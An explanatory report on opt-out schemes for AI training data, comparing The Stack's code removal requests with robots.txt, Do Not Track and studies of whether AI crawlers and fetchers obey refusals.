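# Do robots.txt and Do Not Track Offer a Working Precedent for Opt-Out Registries for Code Used in AI Training?

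## What opt-out signals and opt-out registries are

An opt-out from AI training is a request that the makers of a dataset or model leave someone's work out of it. The best-known opt-out for source code covers The Stack, a series of public datasets for training models that write programs. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first version in 2022. Most of the code comes from GitHub, a website where developers keep their projects in folders called repositories. A developer who finds her repository in The Stack can request its removal by opening an issue, GitHub's term for a public ticket.

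She then depends on strangers choosing to honor her request. Website owners and web users have been in a similar position for decades. Since 1994, site owners have used robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that fetch pages or files automatically and in bulk) should avoid. Do Not Track, a proposal from 2009, let a browser ask websites not to track its user. Compliance with both was mostly voluntary. Does their record give the developer reason to expect her issue to work?

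An opt-out scheme lets a collector use a work until its owner objects, whereas an opt-in scheme requires the owner's agreement first. Most owners of code will never hear that a particular dataset exists, so the rule for owners who say nothing determines what happens to most of the code.

Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025) write in *Content ARCs* that rights holders usually want opt-in because it lets them control how their work is used and paid for, while AI developers reply that nobody can arrange consent for billions of items. Scale is a real obstacle for code too. The crawl behind The Stack v3, which Hugging Face released in 2026, covered 224 million repositories. But under opt-out, the owner would have to find every copy of her work and every AI system that might use it, and keep looking as new ones appear, as Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) at Sony AI point out in *Yes, But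 Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. They focus on music and art, but the burden is the same for a software developer whose request to one dataset maker does not reach the next.

### Signals and registries

An opt-out signal, such as robots.txt or Do Not Track, is a refusal in a standard machine-readable form that data collectors should read when they collect the data. An opt-out registry, such as The Stack's list of removal requests, is a central list of refusals that the maker of a dataset should check before releasing the dataset or training on it.

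A crawler can find robots.txt at a fixed address on the site it is visiting, even if its operator has never heard of the site's owner. To use a registry, a dataset maker has to know it exists, obtain it and match its entries against millions of files. If one project keeps a registry for its own dataset, other companies that crawl GitHub have no particular reason to check it. A developer writing in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on The Stack's Hugging Face page, wanted to avoid this problem with something "akin to robots.txt" for code repositories, which would let him tell everyone at once.

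Balan and colleagues note that a refusal at the level of a website does not travel with files copied elsewhere. Owners can instead write the refusal into the file itself, as some photographers and publishers do with metadata, but many platforms strip metadata on upload. A registry can address this by storing a copy of the refusal under a fingerprint of the content, so that the entry covers the work wherever it appears. A registry that lists only repository names lacks this advantage.

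Opt-out registries are under discussion well beyond code. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that a European Commission study found an EU-wide registry of AI-training opt-outs technically feasible and proposed a pilot with a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies. The registry would supplement the existing signals, and rights holders would choose between the methods, according to *TDM registry*, a blog post by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer.

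### From repository to model

Code reaches a model in stages, and the effect of a refusal depends heavily on the stage at which it arrives. Hugging Face has documented the early stages for The Stack v3. Its engineers took a list of public repositories from two archives of GitHub activity and open-source code. A crawler then downloaded a single snapshot of each repository's main branch, finishing on August 7, 2025. The crawl produced 43.9 billion file entries, many of them only placeholders for images, oversized files and similar items.

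Software then identified the programming language of each remaining file, looked for licence texts and discarded files under licences outside the permitted list. It also grouped near-identical files. For the version intended for training, it kept one file from each group, dropped low-quality material and replaced the email addresses, passwords and names it could detect with placeholders. The result holds 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories. Before each release, Hugging Face removes the repositories of people who have opted out.

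After release, anyone can download the dataset. These downstream users may train a model on it, change it or pass it on. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. The training program gives the model a stretch of code, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text, and the resulting weights are the model.

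Data is easy to remove before training because, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a training dataset can work like a database, where someone can find a record and delete it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how the developers of the second version of The Stack announced the coming training run, set a cut-off date for removal requests and deleted the requested repositories before training began.

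Even at this stage, a request can fail to remove a developer's code. If the licence allows copying, other people can put the code in their own repositories, and *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that such copies are hard to eliminate when the original owner opts out. The Stack v3 keeps only one of several near-identical files for training. If that file is in someone else's repository, deleting the developer's own repository leaves the code in the training data.

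A trained model contains no separate record of each file that could be deleted. Every training file adjusts the same weights, and nobody can identify the part that came from one developer's files. Researchers in machine unlearning, the study of this problem, define success by comparison with a model that never saw the data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines removal as exact if the altered model has the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch without the withdrawn files. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance and does not give the same weights twice. Approximate removal allows a gap between the two distributions, up to a stated tolerance.

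Retraining from scratch meets the exact definition, but *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls it "computationally intractable" for large language models. Methods that need less compute mostly don't meet the definition. Yoon and colleagues argue that many of them teach a model to refuse a question or avoid a particular answer, and that a rephrased question or a little further training can bring the answer back. They also discuss skills that a model may keep. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical reasoning it had no right to use, then stops the model from reproducing those examples. If the model is still better at mathematics because of them, their influence remains. The same would be true of a model that could no longer reproduce a developer's sorting routine but had learned from it how to write one.

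Even successful removal may not give a developer what she wants. A model trained without her files could still produce code much like hers, because models generalise from the rest of their training data, as Bogen and colleagues explain for pictures of Spider-Man. The realistic remedy is to keep her code out of the next model. AI companies train new models regularly, and a request that arrives in time can affect them. This is why Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, want owners to be able to declare their preferences before training, ideally when the data is collected. They acknowledge that if a dataset keeps shrinking as people withdraw, researchers can no longer be sure that they are all working with the same data.

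### What a permissive licence allows

Publicly readable code on GitHub is still under copyright, and a licence sets out what others may do with it. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any reuse, usually on condition of attribution. The MIT licence grants permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", which includes copying, changing and selling it, provided that every copy or substantial portion includes the copyright notice and licence text. Broadly, copyleft licences such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms.

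BigCode chose permissively licensed code for The Stack because it took the licence as a sign that the author welcomed reuse. According to BigCode's *The Stack*, the first release included three weak copyleft licences. BigCode dropped them in the next release and expanded its list of permissive licences to 193. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* states that the third version also contains files in which the licence-detection software found no licence. An author who attaches no licence has not given the public general permission to reuse the work.

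In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* (2026), a thread on the forum of the Linux distribution NixOS, a contributor wanted the project's repositories out of the dataset. Another member asked why anyone would contribute under the MIT licence, which allows any purpose, and then object to training. The contributor saw no contradiction in wanting people to benefit from the work while keeping it out of a training set, and added that the licence's one real condition, the notice, disappears once training starts. The other member advised objecting when choosing a licence, because it is too late once a dataset is being made.

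The wording alone supports the second member on permission, but the question of notice is harder to settle. Hugging Face records where each file came from and which licences it detected, and leaves it to downstream users to comply. *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the page of The Stack's second version, argues that a dataset maker cannot pass that duty to others, and that offering an opt-out does not make up for missing attribution.

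Other objections have little to do with the wording. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that many developers picked their licences before models that write code existed, and give this as a reason for offering an opt-out. People who used it in the early months told the project that training on their code without pay was unfair, that they feared legal liability if a model's output led back to them, or that their code was too poor to learn from. Some wanted opt-in, as did three of the six opted-out developers who answered a survey in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of whom objected to any training without consent, "including even MIT licensed open source code". Six people who chose to opt out and then answer a survey are not representative of developers in general. When BigCode members held interviews and workshops with about 50 people, most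 felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out.

A developer who publishes code under the MIT licence has already given broad permission to use it, and by opting out she asks collectors not to rely on that permission. A website owner who writes a robots.txt file, by contrast, has often given no such permission.

### Seven questions

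An opt-out scheme that looks sound in one respect may fail in another. Seven questions cover the main ways it can fail.

1. Who may express the refusal? Whoever controls a website or a repository is often not the author of everything in it. The NixOS contributor could not opt out on behalf of the organisation that owns the repositories.
2. Does every collector meet it? A company that gets the data from a copy, or has never heard of the registry, will not.
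3. Do the two sides agree on what it means? "Do not copy this" and "do not train on this" are different requests, and a vague one leaves the collector to pick.
4. Do collectors obey it?
5. Can outsiders check? Anyone with enough storage can search a public dataset. A company's private training data is another matter.
6. What follows if a collector ignores it? The answer might be a lawsuit, a fine, a technical block, embarrassment or nothing.
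7. Does it reach data already collected, including copies that other people have downloaded and models that they have trained?

The developer cares most about whether collectors obey an opt-out. Their ability to obey depends on who can refuse, who encounters the refusal and what it means, while their incentive to obey depends on whether anyone checks and what happens if they disobey. Whether an opt-out covers data already collected is a somewhat separate question, because a collector who obeys perfectly from now on may still hold everything it gathered before.

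A web opt-out is a working precedent for a code registry if it did well enough on these questions that people who refused could generally rely on the refusal, and if the reasons it did well also apply to the makers of code datasets. For example, if crawlers obeyed robots.txt because their operators gained something from staying on good terms with websites, that history should reassure the developer only if dataset makers would gain something similar from staying on good terms with her.

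## How search engines came to obey robots.txt

In the web's first years, site owners often could not tell who was running the crawlers that visited them. Putz (1993), in *WWW robots should be identified*, asked crawler operators to publish their crawlers' addresses so that he could identify their visits in his server logs. Some crawlers also did damage by swamping servers with rapid requests, fetching the same files repeatedly, or opening pages that triggered actions, such as recording a vote.

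Martijn Koster, a webmaster, proposed a remedy after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). In a February 1994 message to a mailing list for web developers, *Important* (1994), he suggested that each server could state which parts, if any, crawlers might visit. He called this a "partial solution" and reported that the major crawler writers supported it. By June 30 most crawler writers on a second mailing list had agreed on the text of The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), which includes the warning that it is "not enforced by anybody". A few days later Koster reported in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most crawlers in operation already used robots.txt or soon would.

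The scheme probably spread this quickly because it took so little work to adopt. A site owner needed only a text editor, and a crawler could fetch the site's policy with a single request.

Formal standardisation took another 28 years. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) wanted future versions to appear either with the backing of the W3C, the web's main standards body, or as an RFC, a numbered document in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards. Neither happened for decades, and developers interpreted the file somewhat differently. In July 2019 Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2019), three of them at Google, submitted a draft to the IETF, which published the final version as RFC 9309 in September 2022. By then the large search engines had followed the file for more than twenty years, so its official status cannot be why they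 obeyed it.

The RFC made the rules more precise without giving them any force. Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that the "rules are not a form of access authorization." They advised site owners who need to keep visitors out to use a real security measure, such as a login, and pointed out that listing a path in a public file reveals it to everyone.

### How a crawler reads the file

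A short robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /code/
Allow: /code/readme.html
```

A crawler called ExampleBot requests the file from the top level of the site and looks for the group of rules under its own name, ignoring capitalization. A crawler with no group of its own follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no asterisk group either, no rules apply. ExampleBot has its own group, so it ignores the asterisk group and may fetch everything under /drafts/. To close the drafts to all crawlers, the owner would have to repeat the /drafts/ rule in ExampleBot's group.

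ExampleBot then compares the address of each page it wants with the paths in its group. The address /code/sort.py matches only the rule that disallows /code/, so the crawler should not fetch it. The address /code/readme.html matches both rules, but the crawler may fetch it because the longer rule applies, and the Allow path has 17 characters while the Disallow path has six. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the Allow rule should take precedence. The crawler may also fetch any page that matches no rule. The 1994 version had no Allow lines, so an owner could only list what was off limits.

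Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to have any effect.

Under the RFC, a crawler may fetch anything on a site if its request for robots.txt returns an error code from 400 to 499, such as the familiar "404 not found". An owner who never wrote a file has therefore in effect agreed to crawling, as under any opt-out scheme. If the server itself fails, with a code from 500 to 599, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. After a long outage (the RFC suggests 30 days), it may act as though the file were missing or keep using its old copy.

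### What search engines gained by obeying

In 2000 a federal judge wrote that Yahoo!, Google, Excite and AltaVista all appeared to respect robots.txt, citing a declaration filed in a lawsuit over crawling. Dinzinger, Heß and Granitzer write in *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) that all the major search engine operators generally respect it, though the studies they cite there are about how many websites use the protocol.

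At first there were few crawlers, and their operators were easy to find. Abzug (1996) still wrote of only "dozens of publicly announced robots". Koster kept a public list of active robots, and Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, credited it with putting some pressure on robot authors to behave. An exchange from October 1994 illustrates this kind of pressure. Nick Arnett of the software company Verity had warned the developers' mailing list that his crawler would hit servers "fairly hard". Fielding (1994) replied on the list that this was "just plain irresponsible". Later that day, Arnett (1994) suggested that sites could instead index their own pages and send him the results.

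Search engines also had to revisit sites, because in the 1990s a crawler could learn that a page had changed only by visiting it again. If a crawler's operator ignored an administrator's wishes, the administrator could block the crawler's addresses before its next visit. The search engine would then have lost pages, and the site would have lost visitors from the search engine.

Most sites wanted those visitors, so search engines lost very little by obeying the file. This still seems true of most popular sites. In *75% of the web uses robots.txt*, Andrews reports on a 2026 study in which Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, examined 11,100 leading websites. About three-quarters publish the file, but only 1.4% use it to block crawlers from the entire site. The sites least likely to name particular crawlers are in fields such as logistics and public services, which depend on people finding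 them.

Much of what site owners wanted to exclude in the 1990s was material that a search engine was better off without. In his sample file, Koster warns crawlers away from an "infinite URL space", a set of pages that a program generates endlessly as a visitor follows its links. A crawler that ignored the warning could waste days there. Temporary files and duplicate pages were not worth indexing either.

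American courts later gave search engines another reason to honor opt-outs. Blake Field, an attorney, posted 51 short stories on his website and sued Google for copyright infringement because it stored copies and showed them to users. According to the Association of Research Libraries (2007), he knew that he could have kept Google out with robots.txt. He had also chosen not to use a tag that would have stopped Google from displaying the copies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, in *Blake A. Field VS Google, Inc* (2006), ruled for Google on every ground, including that Field had given it an implied licence. The court reasoned that the tag was a well-known industry standard and that Google could not contact every site owner personally. A 2008 ruling in a similar case followed this reasoning, according to Proskauer (2008), a law firm. Because Google offered a way to refuse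 and honored it, the Nevada court could treat an owner's silence as permission.

### Crawlers with different incentives

The 2000 lawsuit concerned Bidder's Edge, which let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once and gained much less from staying on good terms with the site it crawled. Its founders knew about the convention. A 1997 email exchange involving its co-founder Kimbo Mundy included the statement that "well-behaved robots" were still expected to check robots.txt.

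The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000) how the two companies failed to agree on a licence. Bidder's Edge dropped eBay's auctions when eBay asked, but started listing them again after it found out that rival aggregators were doing so. eBay blocked 169 addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through rotating proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay, and it expected to lose a third of its users without them. Leaving out eBay would therefore have hurt Bidder's Edge far more than leaving out any one site would have hurt a search engine.

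eBay sued, and the judge barred Bidder's Edge from crawling its site without written permission. The legal basis was trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, in this case eBay's computers. eBay estimated that Bidder's Edge made at most 1.53% of the requests it received, but the judge was more worried that other aggregators would do the same if the court let Bidder's Edge continue. eWeek reported that the ruling relied partly on eBay's use of the robots.txt standard, and that Bidder's Edge later closed its service and settled. The robots.txt file helped show that eBay had refused permission, but the legal wrong was the use of eBay's computers.

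The Internet Archive is a harder case because it is a nonprofit library that had honored robots.txt for years. As late as 2015, it told site owners to use the file if they wanted to stay out, according to The Intercept (2023). If a site's current robots.txt excluded the Archive, its Wayback Machine, which shows old copies of web pages, also stopped showing copies made years earlier. When a business closed and someone else acquired its web address, the new holder's file could therefore hide the old site's entire history. The Archive was receiving inquiries and complaints about such cases almost daily.

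In April 2017, the Internet Archive announced in *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) that it planned to stop consulting robots.txt more broadly, as it already had on US government and military sites. It would still accept removal requests by email. The Archive argued that site owners write robots.txt for search engines, excluding duplicate pages and large files to improve their rankings or save on hosting, whereas an archive aims to capture complete pages.

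The archivist Ed Summers objected on his blog, inkdroid (2017). He saw robots.txt as an imperfect part of a conversation between publishers and archives. He argued that if the Archive ignored it, publishers would block its crawler in ways nobody else could see, and the two sides would end up in an arms race.

The Internet Archive moved away from robots.txt gradually, and in 2018 it was still processing some exclusions automatically. It explained that year that it had declined a request from lawyers for the journalist Joy Reid to take down copies of her old blog. Someone then added a robots.txt exclusion for the Wayback Machine to the live site, and the copies disappeared from public view without the Archive's staff knowing. Its subscription crawling service, Archive-It, follows robots.txt by default.

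The Internet Archive now has a form, the *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, on which applicants must show that they controlled the site or account during the period in question. This prevents a new owner from removing a previous owner's pages. It also moves the Archive from relying on an opt-out signal towards running something more like an opt-out registry.

### Fetching and later use

A robots.txt rule covers only whether a crawler may fetch a page, not what the crawler's operator may do with the page afterwards. By 1996 Koster had noticed that some owners used the file to keep crawlers away from a page and others to keep the page out of a search index, and that a crawler could not tell which they meant. He suggested putting a tag in the page itself. Search engines now recognise such tags, including one for asking them not to index a page, but the tags are still not part of the RFC.

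The ambiguity did little harm while most crawlers worked for search engines, because site owners could guess what a crawler was for. In 2007 a group of publishers proposed a more detailed standard, the Automated Content Access Protocol, which would have let them specify how search engines could use extracts and thumbnail images. Dinzinger and colleagues report that it never caught on because some major companies did not support it. Search engines had accepted robots.txt, which mostly excluded pages they could do without, but they were less willing to let publishers set conditions on the pages they wanted.

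The file also belongs to whoever runs the server. Koster called this "the most painful operational problem", since people with pages on a shared machine often could not persuade the administrator to add their rules. A developer with a repository on GitHub has the same problem, because GitHub controls the robots.txt file for its site.

A website's robots.txt does not control access to copies of its pages held elsewhere, so some publishers now worry about the copies in the Internet Archive. The New York Times began "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers and, at the end of 2025, added one of them to its robots.txt. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a spokesperson explaining that AI companies could get Times articles through the Wayback Machine. By May 2026 more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Archive's access, according to a reading list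 compiled by the Internet Archive. The publishers that journalists had interviewed by then could not name an AI company that had taken their work this way. They shut out the Archive as a precaution, because robots.txt gave them no way to admit it while refusing the AI companies that might copy from it.

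## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Companies had been collecting web pages to train language models for years before most site owners knew which crawler names to list in robots.txt. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow robots.txt, so site owners could disallow it. Other AI companies also published their crawlers' names. Robots.txt, a convention developed around search engines, became the main opt-out signal for AI training with almost no change to its rules.

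Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends largely on why it is fetching the page. In researchers' tests, the crawlers that gather training data for the largest American AI companies have usually obeyed. Programs that fetch a page because someone has just asked a chatbot about it often don't check robots.txt at all. Some operators also hide their identity, and a rule addressed to a named crawler cannot stop one that gives a false name.

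### Names for training, search and user requests

An AI company may fetch a page to train a model, to add it to an index that its chatbot can search and cite, or to answer a question a user has just typed. The large companies use a different crawler name, or token, for each purpose. The names below come from Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, and from PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), which also reports the companies' positions on user requests.

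| Company | Training | Search | User request | Does robots.txt govern user requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | "May not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | Google-Extended | Googlebot | Google-Agent | Generally not |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Same position as OpenAI |

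An owner who wants to appear in AI search results but stay out of training data can refuse only the training names:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a large archive of web pages. Filtered versions of that archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). Common Crawl is the web's nearest equivalent to The Stack, since many companies train on a collection that someone else made. A site owner who disallows GPTBot but not CCBot leaves OpenAI another way to get the same pages.

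Refusing CCBot has no effect on the archives that Common Crawl has already published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from Common Crawl. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025, and that text is still in the dataset.

Site owners can refuse Google-Extended in robots.txt to ask Google not to use their pages for some purposes in its generative models. No crawler uses that name, and Googlebot fetches the pages for Google's search engine whether or not the owner refuses Google-Extended. Apple's Applebot-Extended works similarly. These tokens let owners make requests about how their pages are used, whereas robots.txt otherwise controls only fetching. But the owner's server log looks the same whether or not Google respects the request, so the owner has to trust Google to do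 so.

The other tokens leave gaps too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page closed to GPTBot but open to ChatGPT-User could still end up in training data through a chat. Owners can also refuse by name only the crawlers they have heard of. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) explains that the only way to refuse unknown crawlers is to refuse all crawlers, including those of search engines.

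### Who writes a refusal

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly at first. In 2024 Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited the websites behind three AI training datasets. According to *terms.txt* (2026), they found that such restrictions were nearly nonexistent in April 2023 but covered more than 5% of the text in those datasets a year later. Among the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter.

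Popular sites are more likely to disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% disallowed GPTBot from the entire site, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. The rate also varied by type of site, with 34.2% of news outlets disallowing GPTBot but only 4% of shopping sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

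Refusals are rare among lower-ranked sites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German web addresses in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (the Czech Republic) had opted out of AI training. These figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took his lists from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that refuse its crawler. When he drew a random sample from the official Slovak register instead, the Slovak rate was 4.3% rather than 2.9%.

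Few young software companies block AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on October 7, 2026, and found 18 that blocked a training crawler and three that blocked an AI search crawler. Of the 168 that make developer tools, three blocked a training crawler. Although 98 files named GPTBot, only 11 sites blocked it. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but their result is plausible because startups use their websites to attract attention. It is weak evidence of how the same companies feel about their code.

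Some publishers block AI crawlers to gain leverage in negotiations to sell access to their content. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that 484 popular sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange, which owns the programming site Stack Overflow.

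Individuals may not know about robots.txt or be able to edit it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of the file. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of that group thought they would probably use it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about robots.txt and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how, and nine had no control over its contents.

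The researchers then looked at 1,182 artists' websites. More than three-quarters ran on one of eight hosting services, and only one of those, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, offered no way to refuse AI crawlers. Carbonmade, a much smaller host, refused them for every customer.

### When the platform decides

Carbonmade's customers may never have known that they had an opt-out. Lawenda measured how common this is by comparing each site's robots.txt with the templates that web platforms generate. Platform defaults, which apply when users choose nothing, accounted for 15% to 20% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, 71% in Slovakia and 78% in the Czech Republic.

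Nearly all of the Czech figure traces back to one company. Shoptet runs online shops for merchants, and in August or September 2026 it seems to have added this line to the robots.txt files of shops that had not chosen otherwise:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, introduced the format, called Content Signals, in 2025. It lets site owners state what a collector may do with a page after fetching it, with separate settings for search, for use as input to an AI system's answers, and for training. This removes the ambiguity that Koster noticed in 1996. It also applies to every collector without the owner having to name any.

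About 60% of the Czech shops on Shoptet's template had the line. Lawenda calculates that if Shoptet had never added it, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%, within the range of the other countries, instead of 3.82%.

Cloudflare's own tool had much less effect, because customers have to turn it on. It can manage a site's robots.txt and add the refusals, but only 0.3% to 2.1% of the Cloudflare sites in Lawenda's lists used it. Squarespace, a website builder, has a similar switch, which 0.19% of its sites used. On platforms where the opt-out is on by default, 60% to 95% of sites have it.

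A default refusal protects people who would never have edited a text file, but it also gives a collector grounds to argue that the owner made no choice. Lawenda notes that the legal status of such refusals is open. Sites whose platforms write no default rules are open to training, also without any decision by their owners. Mehri and colleagues found Content-Signal lines on 26 of their 569 startup sites but did not test whether any AI company acts on them.

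### Tests of obedience

Liu and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up their own websites with files that refused them access. They tracked 24 crawler names and could observe the behavior of eight. Seven obeyed: the crawlers of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Common Crawl and Meta, and OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. Most of the remaining 16 never visited, and some names, like Google-Extended, don't correspond to a crawler.

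The results were very different for smaller operators. An earlier version of the paper, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), also tested 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants. One read robots.txt and obeyed it, while 20 never requested the file.

Of the surveyed artists who had just learned about robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. They were too pessimistic about the big training crawlers but roughly right about the assistants.

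Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) monitored 130 self-declared bots for 40 days while putting progressively stricter versions of robots.txt on their own servers. Mehri and colleagues and Hutiri and colleagues both cite the main result, that compliance fell as the rules became stricter. This may be partly because bots can follow a mild rule by accident. A bot that would not have requested the closed pages anyway appears to comply until the owner closes pages it does request.

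Bots that collect data for search engine optimisation (raising a site's search ranking) were the most obedient in that study. AI crawlers came in the middle, and search engine crawlers were among the least obedient, despite search engines' long reputation for good behavior. Kim and colleagues traced some violations to bots that used a trusted crawler's name because site owners are likely to let it in. A log entry that names Googlebot may therefore record a visit from a different bot.

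#### Fetches for a user

The most recent tests concern pages fetched at a user's request. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues put pages on servers they controlled and asked AI services questions about them (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Each web address they sent contained a label identifying the service, so they could match requests to services without relying on the name a program gave.

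Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested it. The researchers found no sign that the fetcher of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, requested it either. That fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac and sent a median of six requests per question. Its requests came from addresses on more than a thousand networks. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so most did not come from data centers.

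The servers in this experiment allowed every crawler on every page, so the results don't show what a fetcher does when refused. This hardly matters for OpenAI and xAI, whose fetchers did not read robots.txt and so could obey a refusal only by chance. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, because its fetcher read the file but might still ignore a refusal.

Compliance can change quickly, as it did with ChatGPT-User. Liu and colleagues listed it as a crawler that promised to follow robots.txt and did, although it once visited one of their sites without checking the file. On December 9, 2025, OpenAI deleted the promise from its documentation. It now says that rules for automatic crawling may not apply because a person starts each visit. Google took a similar position in March 2026 when it listed Google-Agent among its fetchers.

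This argument has some merit, since nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt before showing its user a page. But a browser displays the page, with its advertisements, to the person who asked for it, while an AI service reads the page itself and gives the person an answer. Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep fetched pages and use them to answer other people's questions, which makes such a fetch harder to describe as one person's visit.

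Incentives probably matter as well. Leaving one site out of the training data barely changes a company's model, but a customer notices at once if the company's chatbot cannot open a page they just asked about.

#### What the figures count

TollBit monitors bots for publishers and sells licences to their content. According to PPC Land, it reported that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached pages that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, You.com's crawler, each did so on nearly half of the sites that had refused them by name. TollBit earns money from publishers who worry about this, and it counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised. Its count therefore includes requests from ChatGPT-User, for which OpenAI no longer claims to follow robots.txt.

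A low count of violations can also be misleading, because a fetcher can only violate robots.txt on sites that disallow it. Only 9% of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

All of these methods have trouble with crawlers that hide. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to trace them in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visitor slightly different facts. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she came from Los Angeles, the researchers would know which crawler had supplied the page.

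The researchers tested 18 chatbots. Many had received pages through crawlers that posed as ordinary browsers, and several repeated facts that the researchers had shown only to a search engine's crawler. The researchers then used robots.txt to block all crawlers from ten of the sites and questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. The block made little difference where the content was already in an index. This need not mean that any crawler disobeyed, because robots.txt governs new visits, not existing copies. Either way, a site owner who blocks crawlers may still find the site's content in a chatbot's answers.

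### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawlers. Perplexity had already faced repeated reports that it ignored robots.txt. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and also blocked them by name, but still found their pages in Perplexity's answers. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and closed them to all crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these sites, it described their content.

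Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac, using changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated this hidden traffic at three to six million requests a day. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read the robots.txt file and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised requests.

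Perplexity rejected the charge. It said Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic, most of which came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with many customers, which Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that its assistant acts for a person and does not crawl, because it fetches a page when a user asks for it and does not store the page for training.

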